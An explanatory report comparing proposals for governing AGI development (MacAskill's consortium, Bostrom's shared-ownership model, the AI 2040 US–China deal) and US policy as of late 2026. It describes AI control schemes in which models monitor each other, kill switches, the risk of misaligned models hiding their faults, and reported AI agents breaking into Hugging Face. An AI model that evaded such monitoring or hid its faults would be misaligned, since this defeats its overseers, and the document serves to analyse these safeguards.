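MacAskill's draft doesn't name a method for aligning the model. It defines a "safe" model as one that developers have tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and that can't help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan such as a biological attack. It doesn't specify how low the risk of losing control must be. The project would also have a policy on when to scale up, which two-thirds of the votes would have to approve, but the draft doesn't specify what the policy would contain. The same people who work on alignment now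 would probably do it for the project, since it would hire their employers.

MacAskill's plan is meant mainly to give the project a short-term monopoly so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion, when he thinks even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. He expects the project to have a larger lead than the United States would have alone, because several countries would pool their resources.

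Neither list of major decisions includes pausing, so a pause would be an ordinary decision unless the scaling policy settled the matter. The United States could then order or refuse a pause against everyone else's wishes. Other founders could refuse to approve a model's deployment, but the plan doesn't say whether deployment includes use inside the project. The distinction matters because Agent-4 in *AI 2027* becomes dangerous while working on OpenBrain's own research, without any public release. The smaller founders might be able to force a halt by using the kill switches or refusing to unlock the weights, but a government would hesitate to do either to its most powerful ally because of an ambiguous test result.

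The larger training runs also bring the danger sooner. MacAskill accepts this, saying he would gladly have AGI earlier in return for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as MIRI's researchers assume in their treaty proposal, a run 10 times larger is worth about two years of progress, and a run 3 times larger is worth one year. The project might gain a lead about as long as the one Aschenbrenner hopes for. But a bigger jump between models gives researchers fewer chances to find a problem in a weaker model before it appears in a stronger one.

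MacAskill wants the time to come later because AI researchers will then be able to help. He expects them to do far more safety work than people can do now, so a month after they arrive would be worth more than a month today. If they are only about as capable as people, he thinks developers could control them or pay them, even if their alignment is imperfect. This claim is more modest than Aschenbrenner's because it doesn't require the first automated researchers to be trustworthy. But the project would have to stop near human level for long enough to use them, and an ordinary majority could decide to continue development.

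The monopoly might also not extend to countries outside the consortium. MacAskill's plan invites China to join, but he lists the chance that it will refuse as a disadvantage compared with a project under the United Nations. If China refused, the plan would cut it off from trade in AI and give it more reason to build its own.

He himself has doubts about bureaucracy, worse decisions, the novelty of the arrangement, and the concentration of power compared with well-regulated private development. He calls the nine-country membership unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as possibly the only way to get any international control. He has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing the note, and Forethought doesn't plan to continue this line of research.

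### Why the United States might join, and whether it would stay

MacAskill argues that the plan offers the United States most of what it would want from a project of its own. It would run the project day to day, while other countries paid part of the cost and promised chips to the project. Researchers who would refuse to work for the American government alone might join an international project and accept its security rules. If these benefits didn't persuade the United States, allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival project like Airbus, which several European governments set up partly to avoid an American monopoly in airliners.

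In 1963 the Europeans considered threatening to build their own satellites, but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. America's allies are stronger now. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that no American company can replace, so the Netherlands could do real damage by withholding them. That threat would be much weaker once the United States had bought enough chips to finish the work. MacAskill argues that the allies would be asking for so little that their threats might not need to be very credible. He also thinks such a project is more likely if American leaders believe in an intelligence explosion, although he expects they will probably see AI as another invention like electricity. In that case, sharing the cost would be a larger part of the appeal.

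The timing of the second treaty is a larger problem. Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft is temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The Europeans could wait in the 1960s because their position was improving. After AGI, the United States, with a majority of the votes and half the datacentres, might become stronger every month. Hadshar and MacAskill note that it may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance is growing. By the time the members negotiated, the project might have built superintelligence, and the smaller members might have nothing to bargain with.

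### Bostrom's alternative: keep the companies and sell the shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), proposes to keep AGI development in private companies and let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them. He describes this as roughly what already happens. The host government would regulate the companies, and could stop work on more advanced models until they met safety standards. It would also promise not to nationalise them, tax away their profits or force foreigners to sell.

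The model could include many companies or just one. In the version with a single "AGI Corp", the government would help it buy its competitors, waive competition laws and make it harder for anyone else to get advanced chips. Only that version would reduce racing between American companies. Bostrom does not favor either version.

Bostrom thinks investors might trust this arrangement more than a treaty. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the war that Britain and America would continue cooperating on atomic energy afterwards, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended this cooperation. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides even a ratified treaty. The Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, including a foreigner's shares. That is a strong argument against relying on the Intelsat for AGI treaty alone. However,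 if the United States seized AGI Corp, foreign shareholders might be paid in full and still lose their say over superintelligence, which is the main thing MacAskill wants other countries to have.

Bostrom would therefore add physical safeguards. One is a better kind of kill switch, in which several countries regularly send coded messages to the datacentres and the machines stop if too few arrive. If at least four of nine countries had to send messages, any six could halt the work by staying silent, but no smaller group could. A government that seized the datacentre couldn't keep it running by cutting the connection, because the machines would stop without the messages. MacAskill's proposal could use the same design.

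Bostrom also argues that shares would spread the benefits more evenly than nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If all Americans owned an equal part of a national project and nobody else owned any, 4.2% of the world's people would own everything, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's company shares today. The difference is small, though, and the coefficient measures ownership better than control. In Bostrom's example, some of a company's shares have 1 vote each and others, perhaps for its founders, have 1,000. If the founders held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held 1-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely too,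 but the model does not guarantee that.

Some of Bostrom's readers objected to who would profit from the plan. One, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic to avoid adding to the danger, disliked that the plan would make founders and early investors enormously rich for work the reader thinks has made catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, and that society should be reluctant to confiscate money from people who had followed the existing rules.

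Another reader pointed out that investors may lose money if they criticise a company or support strict regulation, which is a serious problem for safety. Bostrom wants politicians and wealthy people in many countries to own shares because they would then resist any attempt to seize the company. But they would also lose money if a government halted training for a year, and they might argue that a long halt amounted to seizure. Bostrom's model would give the whole world a financial reason to continue development, so it would work best if alignment needs little extra time.

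## AI 2040: a US–China treaty that keeps many companies

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, keeps the private companies, as Bostrom would, but has the American and Chinese governments jointly decide how fast those companies may go.

Like *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* is a story told year by year. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group, led the six people who wrote it, including Kokotajlo. They present it as a recommendation to American policymakers, not a forecast. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a digest written with the help of AI, they chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals fall apart once someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of the proposal succeeding.

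They exempt the United States from this test. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as one would expect. So the story can help readers judge whether the plan would work if the United States chose it, but not how likely that choice is.

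### The deal

In the AI 2040 scenario, an American president proposes a deal to China in 2029, when AI companies are about to automate AI research. China's leaders accept because they fear unemployment, unrest and AI that nobody controls. They are also losing the AI race, so they would benefit from a deal that keeps the two countries level.

The first measures are crude. Companies declare their large purchases and sales of chips, the US and China send inspectors to each other's datacentres, and all new training stops for about six months. Companies keep serving customers with existing models. By the end of the year most of the world has joined, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

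Training resumes in 2030 under a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell the models. In 2035 the best models match top human experts in every field, and the ceiling stays at that level while researchers work on alignment. Regulators begin to lift it in 2040.

Superintelligence comes late because governments hold it back. Without a deal, the same group expects AI to become able to automate coding in early 2030 and superintelligence to follow about a year later. Alexander treats 2040 as chosen partly to finish the story, and writes that governments should wait until 2100 if their AI advisers need that long to be sure.

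The Consortium also steers AI progress towards larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a datacentre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. As a result, the world's computing power grows during the slowdown, to the equivalent of 60 billion Nvidia H100 chips by 2034.

### Finding the chips

The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the old ones, and confine nearly all of them to datacentres that both can audit, so neither government has to trust the other. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so most of the work is tracing chips already sold.

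Declarations start with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year, inspectors account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. They cannot trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no records. Satellite images reveal half of the untraced chips, and the governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

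If 2,800 chips are 0.001% of the world's total, that total is about 280 million, and the missing 0.5% is 1.4 million chips, worth roughly $9 billion at the scenario's prices. Alexander puts the hidden share at 1.5% and reports the team's estimate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The legal projects would keep improving during that time, which is one argument for letting development continue. Under a complete halt like the one MIRI proposes, a secret project of the same size would be catching up with rivals that had stopped improving.

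Alexander expects the monitoring devices to take one or two years to develop, and he has recommended grants to groups building them. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new datacentre.

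Some readers thought so much tracking would lead to a surveillance state. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that governments would need to restrict consumer hardware only if production was on course to roughly double, and that makers could then redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a defender conceded that the two governments might adopt the plan and then drift towards a more authoritarian version. The defender also thought the plan would still work without its ban on releasing model weights, and with more private use of AI.

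### Destroying the datacentres if the deal fails

The scenario's figures imply that if the deal collapsed in 2034, both countries could race with over 200 times as many chips as they had in 2029. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster adds little risk. But if the original risk was only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, the extra chips could cause one.

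Larsen and his colleagues propose "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country builds its new datacentres where its rival could easily reach them, so China's are in Canada and America's are in Mongolia. The chips also run only while the rival keeps sending them coded messages, much as in Bostrom's kill switch. If one side cheats, the other can stop the messages or destroy the buildings, which returns both sides roughly to where they were before the deal. Kokotajlo favours remote sites because a government could destroy machines there without killing people or starting a war.

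Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that easy targets can make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence works because enough missiles would survive a first strike to hit back. A government with exposed datacentres might instead strike early, or destroy them because of a false alarm. He also argues that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations without accounting for their own interests as countries.

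The economy in the story strengthens Friedman's argument. AI systems and robots do about 20% of all labour by value in 2032 and about 85% in 2035. By 2035, shutting down the new datacentres would stop most of the world's work, so a government might tolerate a lot of cheating first. The threat to shut them down is most believable in the first few years, when carrying it out would do less damage.

### Research that anyone can read

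The scenario's most unusual rule is that nearly all AI research becomes public. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, keeps datacentres private if they serve customers but not if they train new models. Several companies would put their training datacentres on one campus, where American and Chinese monitors would record what happens.

No person could view the weights or certain parts of the training data. Everything else, including code and the reasoning that models write out, would go into a second store, and anyone could request material from it. Whatever left the campus would also go into a free public database. Outsiders could buy computing time and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

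To keep the weights from leaking out this way, the campus would send out only about one megabyte per second, or about 31 terabytes a year. Alexander writes that a thief would need decades to get a model out over the network. For a 10-terabyte model, that would be true only if the thief could hide stolen data in no more than about 1% of the traffic. A thief who could use all of it would need under four months. So the limit protects the weights only if people also inspect what leaves.

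The plan would knowingly allow algorithms to leak. The supplement's rough guess is that secret projects would obtain 67% of algorithmic progress under full transparency, 47% if auditors released only edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to live on the site and could send nothing out. The plan's designers say they aren't security experts. They accept the leaks because they fear badly made regulation more than secret projects.

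In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra, who researches the risks of advanced AI, calls this transparency the plan's "beating heart" because officials would rely on it to write the rules. They have to decide which training methods are too dangerous and when a model is safe enough to raise the ceiling. At present, the only experts who have seen the latest evidence work for the companies that officials would be regulating. If the evidence were public, a professor or a rival company could find mistakes in a safety case.

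That would improve the argument but might not settle it. AI 2040 was written with knowledge of the same evidence, and its estimates of the chance of an AI takeover under one of the alternative plans range from 20% to 70%.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open research would be disastrous. Most advances in AI came from researchers giving ideas away, he said, so openness would speed up the discovery of an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for disclosure. The project replied that its plan already slows work on algorithms, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would keep the deal stable if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, since each could run it in secret. The first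 reader admitted that secrecy would only delay extinction, which he would still expect within three years.

The supplement concedes two other drawbacks. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests that reveal a model's misbehaviour. The leading companies and much of the American government would also probably oppose the whole idea.

### Why several companies

Larsen and his colleagues think open research removes most of the reason to race. A company's main advantage today is its algorithms, and under the plan its rivals could read them immediately. The supplement gives the example of neuralese, reasoning that people can't read. Most researchers would like to avoid it, but each company studies it in case a competitor develops it first. If research were open, each company could see that no other was trying to develop neuralese, and any company that did would take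 on the danger and have to share the advantage. This might address Kokotajlo's worry that others would take looping further than OpenAI has.

For the same reason, companies would have less incentive to pay for alignment research, since their rivals would also get the results free. Governments would have to require or fund it.

The other reason to keep many companies is to avoid concentrating power. Software is easy to copy, so whoever controls the best AI systems could soon control most of them, and could train a hidden loyalty into them. When dozens of companies in many countries have similar models, people whose government uses AI for propaganda can perhaps turn to a foreign model. Customers can also leave a company whose models don't serve them. Even a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan liked its proposal to limit the gap between the models a company's staff use and those it sells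 to everyone else.

A single project could also publish its research and get much of the outside checking, but if its models had the wrong values, there would be no other supplier to switch to. However, Plan A spreads ownership of AI more widely than authority over it. Two governments set the ceiling for every company in the world, and Alexander describes the other members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

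### What became of the merger in *AI 2027*

Larsen and his colleagues sketch two alternatives that include versions of the merger and the slowdown ending, but they rank both below an agreement with China.

In Plan B, the American companies' staff, chips and algorithms go into one project under the President, who sabotages China's programme to gain time for safety work. The project admits no foreign inspectors, so other countries can't verify what it is doing. Cyberattacks lead to physical attacks, and by 2031 the President must choose between handing control to the AI systems and risking war. Larsen and his colleagues consider even a good version of Plan B significantly worse than Plan A.

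In Plan C, the leading company pauses and its competitors catch up. The leader then resumes work with a fifth of its computing power devoted to safety, and the rest follows the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. *AI 2040*, by the same writers, calls this "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because a few months of caution would leave safety teams too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

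Eli Lifland, one of the six writers, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. He is not at all confident in the exact figures. The last column gives the range of guesses from five of the writers.

| Plan | What happens to the companies | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
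|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deal with China | Many, in several countries, with open research | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | One American project under the President | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: American regulation | They stay separate and slow down by at least two months | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leader slows down | They stay separate, and the leader gives up some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
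| D: race | They compete at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

By these numbers, merging the companies and attacking China would gain only five percentage points over ordinary domestic regulation, well within Lifland's uncertainty. The comparison doesn't isolate the merger's effect, because the plan also risks war. Plan A does better mainly because it allows several times as much time. Lifland also counts a million years of safety researchers' work under Plan A, against 200 under Plan D.

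### How the researchers align their models

During the early 2030s the companies rely on control, which means making sure an AI can't do serious harm even if it tries to. The models stay in secured datacentres, where models from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Testers constantly try to defeat the security, and use AI systems that act as if they were misaligned. Researchers also build a few models that are actually misaligned, under strict isolation, to find out what they could do.

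Safety doesn't depend on the models being trustworthy until the next stage. Researchers then use better training data, new training processes and interpretability to produce expert-level models that are honest and cooperative, though not certain to be so in every situation. During the pause that begins in 2035, vast numbers of these models do alignment research, perhaps thinking 100 times faster than people. The goal is to replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI whose behaviour people can prove things about.

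Around 2040, governments give AI control of some of the most dangerous powers, including nuclear weapons, while people still make ordinary policy. Alexander explains that the writers worry more about a human leader breaking the deal by then than about the AI. After the handover, people could no longer shut the AI systems down.

Aschenbrenner would also have AI systems align their successors, but during an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2040*, capabilities stop advancing for five years at a level where people might still contain a mistake. Kokotajlo thinks three months would be absurdly short for alignment work, because a clever misaligned model could hide its faults and developers may have to restart training several times. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for people alone, but finds a few years plausible with a billion honest AIs doing the research.

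The story assumes that the researchers get those honest models. Alexander acknowledges the circularity and suggests that people first get whatever useful work they can from models they only partly trust. The story also assumes that someone can find a kind of AI that allows proofs, and that control holds until then, although control is already reaching its limits in the story's late 2030s. The models' written reasoning is supposed to stay readable because nobody is racing, but monitoring may get harder anyway, as Pachocki warned.

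More time makes each of these steps easier to check but doesn't guarantee that any of them will work. If alignment stays unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Even under Plan A, individual writers put the chance of an AI takeover at 19% to 30%.

### Whether to go slower

Several critics wanted a longer delay, but Alexander gives four reasons against one. First, a deal could collapse. New START expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, the hidden chips become more dangerous with time. Third, chips and algorithms will improve until someone can train a dangerous model on university equipment, and inspectors will then be unable to enforce the deal. Fourth, a world without advanced AI still has to survive pandemics and nuclear weapons.

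Larsen and his colleagues nonetheless think a complete halt, which they call Plan S, might be better than Plan A. But they expect a halt to break down within about a decade. The race would then resume with less alignment research done, because researchers would have had only old models to study. The choice between the plans therefore depends on how long a treaty would last and how hard alignment is.

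A commenter on the launch post proposed using a long halt to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve alignment themselves. Kokotajlo's team had left this idea out of Plan S. A team member replied that raising the whole population's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and that a small group of enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

Another commenter suggested reversing the Consortium's policy by severely limiting chips and doing much less to slow algorithms. He thought that might gain 15 to 30 years by itself. This version would avoid the extra chips that worry Forethought, and governments could make it work without putting datacentres in Mongolia. But algorithms would keep improving, and nobody could undo those improvements if the deal failed. One of the scenario's defenders counted the idea among about five plans that could compete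 with Plan A.

### Whether either government would sign

Kokotajlo compares the negotiations with the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials planned together for years while Soviet agents spied on the Manhattan Project. He expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to be in constant contact, with no single treaty signing. He also thinks AI gives each government a stronger reason for restraint than nuclear weapons did, because its own AI might turn against it. But the wartime allies had a common enemy whose armies everyone could see, whereas many officials don't believe AI is dangerous.

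The United States would have to give up more than China. In *AI 2040*, it gets 35% of the world's computing power, compared with about 70% in *AI 2027*, while China gets 20% and everyone else shares 45%. American companies would also publish their algorithms. The story takes for granted that the United States will use good judgement.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why the American government doesn't take over the companies, which it could do under the Defense Production Act and might be popular for doing. The reader doubted that any president who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Plan B includes such a takeover, but the objection still applies to Plan A. A government strong enough to move nearly every AI chip into inspected datacentres could also take over the companies, and the scenario depends on it choosing not to.

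Others doubted the economics that are supposed to win voters over. Hamamoto quotes James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who saw no realistic path to the story's 50% growth in 2032. The writers are also unsure of their figures.

The AI 2040 team gave its own plan a 3% to 15% chance in Hamamoto's account and a 5% to 20% chance in the July interview, where Kokotajlo included outcomes similar to the plan. He had revised his estimate by the time he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast. In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed only to hold a dialogue about AI.

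Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In August his group suggested, among other options, that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research they share openly, leaving 5% for everything else. Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. He told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and proposed cutting that to about 10%. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. If he is right, the United States could gain some of the time it wants without a treaty or a merger.

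## What governments had set up by December 2026

By December 2026 the US government was running a large programme for using AI in science, had a voluntary safety agreement with six technology companies, and was waiting for a task force's report. It had not announced a project of its own to build AGI, and the leading AI companies still competed with each other. Legislators had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but no group of states had opened a joint frontier laboratory.

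### The Commission's recommendation

The closest thing to an official call for a national project was still the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 proposal for a programme to race to AGI, the first recommendation in its annual report. The report defined AGI as AI that equals or beats people in every cognitive domain and would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is close to what most researchers call superintelligence.

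The Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and datacentre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, so that manufacturers would have to fill those orders first. Both measures would have sped up the companies without merging them or giving anyone the authority to stop them, although a programme that closely followed the Manhattan Project might eventually have merged them. Hastings-Woodhouse would use the same Act to bring frontier development under a board that can halt it.

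Congress did not create the programme. A year later President Trump launched an initiative that was also compared to the Manhattan Project but had a different purpose.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), in which he calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison has some basis, because the Energy Department runs the mission and several of its laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, date from that project.

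The stated aim is to speed up the use of AI in scientific discovery. The Energy Department builds a shared platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific datasets, AI tools and robotic laboratories. Researchers use the platform to work on a list of national challenges. The President's science adviser coordinates the other agencies.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) set out the first list of challenges in February, along with the goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. One challenge is to make decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster. Eleven of the 26 concern nuclear energy, nuclear materials or nuclear weapons. As more agencies joined, the list grew to 33, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission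 to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The additions include finding the causes of chronic disease and searching NASA's archives for discoveries.

In July the government chose its first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. In October the department added six first-phase projects and 12 second-phase awards, which were worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. It put the first year's total at 297 projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes projects that include a computer model of a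 fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software to run particle accelerators.

The funding is harder to determine. Scientific American noted at the time that Trump's order set no budget. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives a total for more than 15 agencies, but they are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so part of the sum may not be new spending. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

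Companies had pledged more than $800 million by July and $2.5 billion by late November. The pledges include computing power, access to models and tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of a model), according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The article also reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis work, and the department was operating under a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding".

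If every pledge were new money, the agencies and companies together would contribute about $7.5 billion. That is a quarter of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money, and Aschenbrenner's Project would need trillions of dollars.

### Whether Genesis builds frontier models

Trump's order requires the platform to support "large-scale model training" and the government to train "scientific foundation models", which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in a field. Someone who read only the order might therefore expect a government competitor to OpenAI.

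*Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Energy, describes the mission's general-purpose AI agents as "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". Staff at the 17 national laboratories tune those models for the department's needs and train specialised ones for subjects such as chemistry and materials. The government is thus a customer of the frontier developers. If they all stopped development, Genesis would have no newer general models to build on.

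Genesis-Science-1 is the only model that carries the mission's name. The Department of Energy (2026) announced it in August as the first of a family of open-weight models for science, which anyone can download. Arcee AI, a private company, is making it. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the company secures the computing power, chooses the data and trains the model, while government scientists supply material, set test problems and check the results. The model is meant to carry out scientific computing tasks and keep a record that others can reproduce.

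That division of labour is sensible for a scientific tool, but nearly the reverse of a national AGI project. Aschenbrenner wants the state involved largely because he thinks only a state can keep the weights secret, whereas here the government is paying its own scientists to help a company make weights that the company will give away. Secrecy and open release are each reasonable for the models they concern.

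Genesis does very little that bears on alignment. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists the original 26 topics, and none is about making AI reliable. The only safety mentioned in the titles is that of nuclear plants. The White House's July list adds nothing on alignment, though it includes using AI to speed up the design and certification of nuclear weapon components.

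The fact sheet promises open benchmarks to test each model's robustness, scientific validity and safety. Those tests could be useful, since a laboratory that relies on an AI system to run experiments needs to know when the system is wrong. But researchers can usually check a prediction about a material by making the material, while alignment researchers worry mainly about AI outputs that nobody can check.

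Trump's order also requires the energy secretary to vet the platform's users, protect it from hackers, and report every year on its capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships. The order doesn't require any report on what the models might do that their users didn't intend, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train.

### The Accord and a change of vocabulary

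The US government's main response to the dangers of frontier AI was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the accord, each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

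The Accord is voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such promises can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. A company that ignored its own auditor might have trouble defending itself after an accident. But even the strictest board committee can halt only its own company, which then falls behind the other five, so the Accord leaves racing roughly unchanged. Vice President Vance said at the time that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

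On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, so official American documents can use it for a spam filter as well as for a system more capable than any person. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

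Several government projects are now labelled as superintelligence projects, but none is trying to build superintelligence in the usual sense. In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's programmes continue unchanged. The Genesis awards of October are described as work to "advance Super Intelligence", but they fund studies of geothermal reservoirs and enzymes.

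### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but most reports name only the four. According to the biographies in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, all four have law degrees and none has had a career in AI research.

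The Force's task is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America keeps its lead and the public benefits. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its first job is to report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do about them.

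Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that the Force will not be a research laboratory. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* points out that Trump has not said what powers, if any, the Force has. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would review existing law and consider what Congress might do. He expects AI oversight to develop through discussion, much as banks worked out their risk models with financial regulators.

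Banks and their regulators worked out those models over decades, after many failures that the economy survived. Clayton seems less worried about moving too fast than about falling behind. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because rivals known and unknown would then become more dangerous. Aschenbrenner says something similar, but he wants the lead so that the country has room to slow down, which Clayton did not mention.

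In November the Justice Department created its own task force to stop foreign states and criminals from misusing American AI. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in the announcement that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This is about as plainly as the government has said that it means to leave building AI to companies. The White House's web page is consistent with this approach. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens by declaring that America is in a race and intends to win, then presents Genesis, the export of American technology, faster permits for datacentres and a competition for schools.

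### Talks, a letter and two bills

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The announcement followed a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Axios calls the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue, but the Chinese government calls them simply a dialogue on AI. The two sides planned another exchange by November.

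The incident channel could help if a model escaped from one country's datacentres into the other's, since each government would want to know quickly whether it was under attack. The channel would not slow AI development, and the two governments have not agreed to any of the first measures in the deal described in *AI 2040*.

In October about 400 scientists published a letter asking for an international body to set standards for containment, which means keeping AI systems under their developers' control. Such a body would regulate AI developers but not build AI itself. It could make companies' precautions more equal, so that careful developers were at less of a disadvantage, without any government giving up its own industry. Containment is a narrower problem than alignment because a developer can contain a system without knowing its goals, at least until the system is capable enough to escape.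 A standards body would therefore do the most good in the years before superintelligence, and its members would still need a rule about when to stop development.

Two bills would supply that rule. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced one that would ban superintelligence and set up government oversight, according to TMZ's *President Donald Trump Reveals Super Intelligence Force Staff* (2026). Miotti is campaigning for it and for a similar bill in Britain. The bills would enact the MAGIC design's prohibition but not its laboratory. The American bill would need its own careful definition of superintelligence, because the executive branch now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI.

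Europe has plans for a public frontier laboratory but has not built one. The most detailed plan is still the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint.

Ordered roughly from talk to control, the measures look like this:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who would build frontier models | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Agreed | Companies in each country, as now | Coordination between governments |
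| Super Intelligence Force | Preparing a report | American companies, as now | Coordination within one government |
| White House Accord | In effect, voluntary | American companies, as now | Self-policing |
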